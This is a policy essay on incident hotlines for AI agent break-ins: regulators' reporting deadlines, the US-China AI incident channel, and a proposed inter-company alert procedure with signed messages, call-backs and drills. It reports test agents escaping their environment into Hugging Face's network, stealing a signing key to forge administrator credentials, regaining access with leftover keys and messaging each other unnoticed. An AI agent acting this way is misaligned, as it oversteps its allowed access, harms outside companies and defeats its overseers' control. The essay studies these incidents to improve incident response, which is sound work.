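California's definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if somebody is hurt as a result. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

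The break-in at Hugging Face probably met none of these conditions. Nobody was hurt, the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, and the agents were taking part in a hacking test. A developer could therefore lose control of its agents for days while they took over another company's servers, and not have to report it to California.

The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits much better, but The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. OpenAI's agents ran mainly on a prototype that the company never meant to sell, which supports that argument. The Commission's guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, so they can cover a model still in testing, but it is less clear that they cover one that will never reach the market.

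Even where these laws apply, they do not create a hotline, because a company could meet every deadline in the table and still tell the authorities only after the damage was done. OpenAI identified its models as the source on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the break-in began. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August.

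A report to a regulator also contains different information from an alert to a victim. Under the European code, companies report the incident, its likely causes and their response, then send updates and a final report. This suits a regulator trying to learn from accidents, but a victim needs a server name and a list of passwords to cancel, even if the sender doesn't yet know the cause. None of these laws requires the recipient of a report to pass such details to the victim the same night.

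The nuclear rules require a phone call within hours and a report within two months, which shows that a regulator can have both. California could build on the warning centre that its Office of Emergency Services already runs around the clock for earthquakes and chemical spills, though the staff would need training to act on a message about stolen login credentials.

A developer that operates worldwide would then have to call regulators in Sacramento, New York and Brussels during an incident. It would be better to call one agreed office, which would inform the others. In the United States, the natural candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models before release under agreements with the main developers. CAISI cannot fine anyone, so a company has less to fear from calling it. It also cannot order a company to stop its agents.

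### How Washington and Beijing came to agree on a channel

If the agent has broken into a company in China, an American regulator can do little alone. But the two governments have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

Ruhl proposed such a line in June 2024, a few weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI safety. In one of his examples, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the United States might want to tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions are unintended. In another, an AI system from a third country starts accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and China calls to ask for help.

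He thought the two governments could either build a dedicated line or agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing ones. One precedent he drew on was the 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents and certain planned missile launches. He suggested that an AI version could include advance notice of major training runs. That would go well beyond a hotline, because training runs are not accidents or emergencies and developers guard their training plans closely.

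The idea made little public progress until May 2026, when President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two sides would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). China announced a government dialogue on AI.

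Bessent made the more specific offer in Manhattan on 20 September, when he proposed to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that issue. China did not respond publicly to the offer at first. Its commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

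Agreement came within the week, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
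| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese statement does not. The difference would matter little if the governments had defined "incident", but they have not, so officials in Beijing and Washington could each interpret the term to suit the occasion.

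ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also promised at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. That agreement might cover a runaway drone and the other a runaway commercial agent, but nobody has publicly defined the boundary between the two.

### What remains open

The day after the summit, Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to keep talking through the AI dialogue (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026), but gave no details of the channel.

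In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected Trump and Xi to take the dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen the following week. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

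A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its account matches what the two governments had published. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

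The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November does not seem to have changed this. Trump opposed global AI rules there, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The main AI result Bessent announced afterwards was that humans should always be involved in military decisions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced who will respond on the channel, or whether the separate AI exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

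The 1963 memorandum also left "emergency" undefined, but its annex specified how the line would work. Nobody has published an equivalent annex for the AI channel.

On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing, modelled on the one to Moscow, for major AI malfunctions and losses of control, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The two governments had already agreed on a channel, so the domestic part of her six-point plan may be more useful. It includes binding safety standards, independent audits and the reporting of serious failures. Washington can warn Beijing about an American AI agent only if the developer has reported the problem to Washington. The plan would need legislation or executive action.

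Britain has also shown interest. Blaise Metreweli, the head of its foreign intelligence service, MI6, said at the Doha Forum on 5 December that Britain and China "can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting" without agreeing on everything. Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, reports that she also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. Her proposal is far from a working hotline, but a British line could help if the United States and China stopped talking.

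### How a company's warning would get to China

The most detailed public design is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote after the May summit. They recommend a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, which they think would survive political quarrels better than a military one. They would limit it to urgent technical facts and keep it in working order through regular non-emergency exchanges. The existing telephone link between the defence ministries would be a poor substitute because setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice.

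As one option, they suggest the State Department as the American host, with CAISI providing technical knowledge and contact with the developers. The Chinese hosts could be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there. If the governments chose this arrangement, a warning that an American developer's agent was inside a Chinese company's network would change hands six times:

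| Handover | How it could stall |
|---|---|
| Engineer to the company's management | The engineer isn't sure whose servers the agent has entered, or the lawyers want to wait |
| Company to CAISI | Nobody at CAISI is on duty, or the company sees no obligation to call |
| CAISI to the State Department | Officials argue over whether the incident is serious enough, or whether the warning would reveal too much |
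| State Department to the Chinese foreign ministry | The line is down for political reasons, or no one may answer without approval from above |
| Foreign ministry to the Cyberspace Administration | Diplomats do not understand the technical details, or suspect a trick |
| Cyberspace Administration to the Chinese company | Officials begin an investigation before they tell the victim |

If each of the six handovers takes two hours, the warning arrives after 12 hours, about as long as OpenAI's agents needed to take over much of Hugging Face's network. If each takes 20 minutes, it arrives after two hours. Reliability matters as much as speed. If each handover has a 90% chance of working promptly, the chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Removing anyone from the chain helps, as does requiring those who remain to forward the message before discussing it.

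The third handover may be the hardest. Bessent's offer covered incidents serious enough to be national security events, and a break-in at a medium-sized Chinese software company would probably not qualify. Karson and Koh set a similarly high threshold, requiring an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent large-scale response. Such a threshold keeps the channel free for the worst cases, but would exclude most break-ins companies have disclosed so far. Officials might also hesitate to admit, just before a summit, that an American model had hacked a Chinese hospital.

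Karson and Koh would also keep questions of attribution (who did it, and on whose orders) off the channel so that it isn't used for accusations. That is understandable, but a Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would want to know whose agents were in its network and whether the American government was behind them. The channel could allow a neutral question, such as "Is this system yours, and can you stop it?", and leave blame for later.

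A warning from China to the United States would start faster, at least on paper. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require companies to report fairly serious cybersecurity incidents on their own networks to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. These rules are aimed mainly at victims, so a Chinese developer whose agent had broken into an American company might not think they applied. Karson and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries. The American recipient might also distrust the warning. AsiaOne reported that Bessent spoke in November of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and an official who shares his view might suspect that the developer's admission was a cover story.

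The developer could avoid most of the chain by writing directly to the victim. Many Chinese technology companies publish an address for security reports, and China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, accepts reports from abroad. The message might go unread or look like a fraud, but it could arrive within minutes, and the engineers would not have to wait for the diplomats. If the developer told CAISI at the same time, the American government could confirm through the official channel that the warning was genuine and that nobody had ordered the break-in, which a company cannot do on the government's behalf.

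Stanciuc cites a *Nikkei* report that American officials had intended to ask developers in both countries to share information about threats. The two summit statements mention only the governments when they describe the channel. Unless the governments add the companies, officials in Beijing and Washington may have a working line but no way of knowing for the first several days of a crisis that they should use it.

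## Setting up the line and testing that it works

A company can write its own plan for warning others, but the plan does not oblige anyone to listen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the chip maker NVIDIA, which intends to notify other developers of severe hazards through its security bulletin. Rival developers have no duty to check that bulletin, so they could miss a warning posted overnight.

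*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) treats the 2026 break-ins as a failure of coordination between organisations and draws its remedy from emergency services. When social media multiplied the channels people used in a disaster, independent responders agreed on standard procedures. Israeli and Jordanian teams practised one such procedure across their border in a simulated earthquake. Coordinating after an earthquake is easier because neither side has a fault to hide, but the approach suits companies that no single authority commands.

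A procedure for AI developers could look like this (the time limits are suggestions):

| Step | Rule | Sign that the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Members | The Frontier Model Forum's six companies, plus an entrance for victims and testing firms | Members often need to warn someone who is not on the list |
| 2. Emergency | An AI agent or a thief is inside someone's systems, or may still have access | Too broad: frequent false calls. Too narrow: companies learn of break-ins from the news |
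| 3. Sender | The engineer on duty, without asking the chief executive | Long gaps between finding an incident and sending the alert |
| 4. Identity | A signed message and a call back to a listed number | An impostor succeeds in a drill, or staff turn away genuine callers |
| 5. First message | A short form with no account of the cause | The recipient has to write back for basic facts |
| 6. Acknowledgement | A person replies within 10 minutes, or the alert goes to a second person | Missed drills, especially at night |
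| 7. Recipient's duties | Check the named systems, cancel passwords, keep the logs, report back within an hour | Quick acknowledgements with no action after them |
| 8. Review | Both companies compare their records within two weeks | The same delay turns up in two incidents |

### Direct links or a hub

If every pair of companies has its own link, six companies need 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 links, and 20 companies need 190. If each company connects to a neutral hub instead, six companies need six links, and 20 need 20. Links cost very little on today's internet, but somebody has to keep the names, phone numbers and encryption keys up to date. In a group of six, a company that changes its duty phone has to tell the five others if they are linked in pairs, but only the hub if they share one.

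A hub also gives outsiders such as Hugging Face a single place to put a question to all six developers.

But a hub is a single point of failure. Suppose the hub and every link each fail 1% of the time. A direct message then gets through 99% of the time. A message through the hub needs the sender's link, the hub and the recipient's link to work, so it gets through 97% of the time (0.99³). When the hub fails, all 15 pairs lose contact at once. With direct links, two companies whose link has failed can still pass a message through a third.

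Someone who broke into the hub could also read every alert and learn which companies had an intruder, and where. The companies can prevent this by encrypting messages so that only the recipient can read them. The operator then can't reject messages on forbidden subjects, so the sender's software would have to check the form before encrypting it. The operator would still see who wrote to whom and when, and three alerts from one developer in one night would suggest that it had a security problem.

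The best arrangement for six companies is probably a hub with direct links as backup. The hub keeps the directory and carries the alerts, and the sender's terminal switches to a direct link if the hub does not confirm delivery within a minute. If the two routes fail independently, at least one works 99.97% of the time.

The Frontier Model Forum could run the hub. Its May 2026 slides state that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, so companies need not fear that a call to the hub is a formal report. But the Forum would have to hire night staff. Its own issue brief warns that a mechanism for receiving reports is not the same as the capacity to act on them.

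Another possible host is the standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. But that body would also judge its members' safety, so a company may not want to admit a problem to it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would instead have government agencies coordinate warnings, starting with a voluntary pilot. It also recommends deciding who is responsible for the response before an incident occurs, which would be sensible for a private hub too.

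### Who may send an alert

The engineer on duty should be able to send the agreed alerts without involving anyone else. Some of the staffing already exists. OpenAI has response leads and on-call rotations for incidents, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

The person on call has to be able to recognise an emergency. On 5 July 2026, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages the agents had been leaving each other on the server. The tests resumed two days later. The company is now defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may decide to notify affected outsiders.

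The trigger for a hotline alert should be something an engineer can observe, such as an agent using a password or running a program on a machine its developer does not own. That way, the engineer does not have to judge how serious the incident is. Any message other than the agreed alerts, such as a reassurance about a release date, should go to executives and lawyers first.

Testing firms need the same permission, because their engineers may see an agent escape before the developer does. One such firm, Irregular, ran the test environment in all three of Anthropic's cases. Since 1959, the US government has had a system called CRITIC to send top officials, including the president, urgent warnings of national security threats. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests adapting it to warn of dangerous AI capabilities, and notes that government contractors would need authority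 to write such warnings.

### Proving who is calling

An impostor who sounded like a rival's head of security might persuade the engineer on duty to shut down servers, hand over logs or ignore a real alert. Recognising the voice offers little protection. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites an experiment with cloned voices of more than 200 people, in which listeners took the clone and the original for the same person in about 80% of trials. Knowing the speaker may not help much either. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which participants who heard a clone of a familiar professor's voice recognised it correctly in only 37% of cases.

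People also reject genuine voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Choong, 2026) found that listeners identified 71% of fake recordings but accepted only 64% of real ones, compared with 73% in earlier research. If 100 of 1,000 callers were impostors and engineers judged by ear at these rates, they would believe 29 impostors and turn away about 320 genuine callers. Engineers may do better in a live conversation than listeners did with recordings, but a company should not depend on that.

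A digital signature is much safer. The sender's device computes a number from the message and a secret key. The recipient's device can check that the number matches the message but can't produce one itself, and changing a single letter of the message makes the check fail. Each message also needs a time and a serial number, so that nobody can record an old alert and pass it off as new.

The hotline's secret key must stay off the company's ordinary network. On 13 July OpenAI's agents stole a signing key from an internal server and used it to forge an administrator's credential, which the server accepted. An agent that stole the hotline key the same way could tell the victim that the alert was a false alarm.

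Since someone could also steal the device, the engineer who receives an alert should phone back before doing anything drastic. The engineer dials the number in a directory the companies exchanged in person, never a number given in the message, and asks for the next unused code on a printed list. If the person who answers can't give the code, the engineer can still look at the server named in the alert, because checking the company's own logs does no harm.

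### The first message and the reply

A form with seven fields is enough:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Code | "Our agent is in your systems" |
| Certainty | Confirmed |
| First seen | 02:10 UTC |
| Systems involved | Build server 14 |
| Accounts to lock | deploy-7 |
| Have the agents stopped? | One has; others unknown |
| Reference | Alert 31, duty desk |

The form doesn't ask for the cause, because the sender seldom knows it yet. It also omits the model's name, for the same legal reasons that companies don't share release plans on the line. Karson and Koh suggest basing a template for governments on existing schemes such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. Those schemes are mainly for describing an incident in some detail, so they would be more useful for the review afterwards.

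The recipient's terminal can confirm delivery in seconds, but a person should also acknowledge the alert within 10 minutes to show that someone has read it. If the first two people on the list each do this 90% of the time, and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that one of them replies within 20 minutes is 99%. SpaceX's operator missed ESA's warnings because of a fault in the paging system, so the alert should reach the second person through a different system.

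The engineer who acknowledges an alert only has to check the named systems, lock the accounts, save the logs and report within an hour whether the agent was there. The recipient doesn't have to accept the sender's explanation or promise not to complain to the authorities.

In the review, both companies compare their records to find any delays. Anthropic describes its approach as a "blameless postmortem", in which it planned its fixes as if it alone were responsible, though its testing partner had also misunderstood the set-up. It was also in talks with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about an outside review of the records. An outside reviewer would be useful for hotline incidents too, because each company has an interest in finding that the other caused the delay. *The Crowd in the Machine* recommends deciding in advance what evidence companies must keep and which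 outsiders may see it.

### One night, run twice

All times in this exercise are invented. At 02:10 a developer finds that one of its agents has logged in to a rival's build server with a stolen password. The engineer on duty stops the agent five minutes later, but the rival is still at risk because other agents may have the password. This worry is realistic because on 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

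| Event | Ordinary contacts | Over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Developer finds its agent in the rival's server | 02:10 | 02:10 |
| Engineer stops the agent | 02:15 | 02:15 |
| Engineer has permission to warn the rival | 03:35 | 02:15 |
| Warning goes out | 03:40 | 02:20 |
| Someone at the rival reads it | 07:25 | 02:26 |
| Rival is satisfied that it is genuine | 08:00 | 02:30 |
| Rival locks the account | 08:25 | 02:55 |
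| Developer's lawyers release the agent's full logs | 15:00 | 15:00 |
| The companies agree on the cause | Three days later | Three days later |

Without a hotline, the engineer wakes a manager, who wakes a lawyer, and they spend an hour discussing what to admit. They then send the warning to the rival's published security address, where nobody reads it until morning. The first person to see it suspects it is fake and calls the sender's switchboard to check.

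The line saves 330 minutes. Of these, 219 come from having somebody awake at the other end, 80 from giving permission in advance and 31 from the faster identity check. The companies could save 299 minutes, about 90% of the total, with just a duty list and a standing instruction to their engineers. The case for a formal line is that regular tests would show when the duty list was out of date.

Only the first message goes out without legal review. The agent's full logs may describe an unreleased model, so the lawyers read them before the rival does, starting at nine in the morning in both versions.

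A line would also not immediately resolve doubt about what caused an incident. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its break-in and still did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Even if it had asked the developers over a line, they would have had to search their records before answering.

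The line also cannot speed up anything that happens before the developer understands what it has found. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later.

Suppose the engineer needs two hours to work out who owns the server, because the rival rents it from a cloud company. With the line, the rival now locks the account at 04:55. With ordinary contacts, it still does so at 08:25, because the warning would have sat unread until morning. The line's advantage shrinks to three and a half hours. The engineer could recover some of those two hours by asking all the members through the hub whose server it is.

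### Drills

Developers and governments already rehearse AI emergencies. In June 2024, a US government cyber defence group ran a simulated AI incident with companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed a report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, power or telecommunications.

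A hotline drill can be much simpler. The hub sends one company an alert at an unannounced hour, in the same form as a real one, and reveals that it is an exercise once someone acknowledges it. These drills test how people respond, since the hourly test messages between computers check only the equipment. Some drills should include an impostor with a cloned voice.

The drawback of drills is that they look like emergencies, so they reduce the share of alerts that are real. If a company receives two real alerts and two false alarms a year, half of its alerts are real. Adding four drills a year reduces that share to a quarter, and adding 12 reduces it to an eighth. Four seems a fair compromise, though with so few drills it takes time to learn how reliably companies respond. If six companies together acknowledged 22 of their 24 drills in time in the first year, the rate would be 92%, but the true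 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 98%. A single company's result for that year would be based on only four drills, so it would be very weak evidence of that company's reliability.

### Measuring whether the line helps

| Measure | What to look for | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drills that a person acknowledged within 10 minutes | Above 90%, at night as well as by day | The figure for all members together |
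| False emergency calls | A few each year | The total, with the general reasons |
| Incidents that the recipient first learned of by other means | A falling share | The total, once the incidents are public |
| Decisions that changed after a call | At least some in most real incidents | A count by an outside reviewer, without details |

Publishing each company's drill results would put pressure on the slow ones, but it would also show attackers which security desks are slow to respond. Members should see the individual figures, and the public only the combined figure. The organisers of the 2024 exercise kept their scenario secret, which Axios describes as standard practice, but publishing a response rate would not reveal the scenario.

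A year without false calls would be a bad sign, because it would probably mean engineers were waiting to call until they were certain. The count of incidents discovered other than through the line will always be too low, because it leaves out undiscovered break-ins.

Changed decisions are the closest measure of escalation prevented, but also the hardest to record accurately. Afterwards, people tend to believe that they would have done the right thing anyway, or that the expensive new line kept them from making a mistake. The engineer who acknowledges an alert could therefore write down in one sentence what the company was about to do, such as close the case, call the police or accuse a competitor. The reviewer later compares this with what the company did. The notes should stay confidential, because they may reveal business plans and would be useful to anyone suing the company.

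With perhaps two real emergencies a year, these counts would take many years to prove anything. The companies should still agree at the start on what would make them close the line, for example if recipients already knew the information in most of the alerts sent in its first three years.
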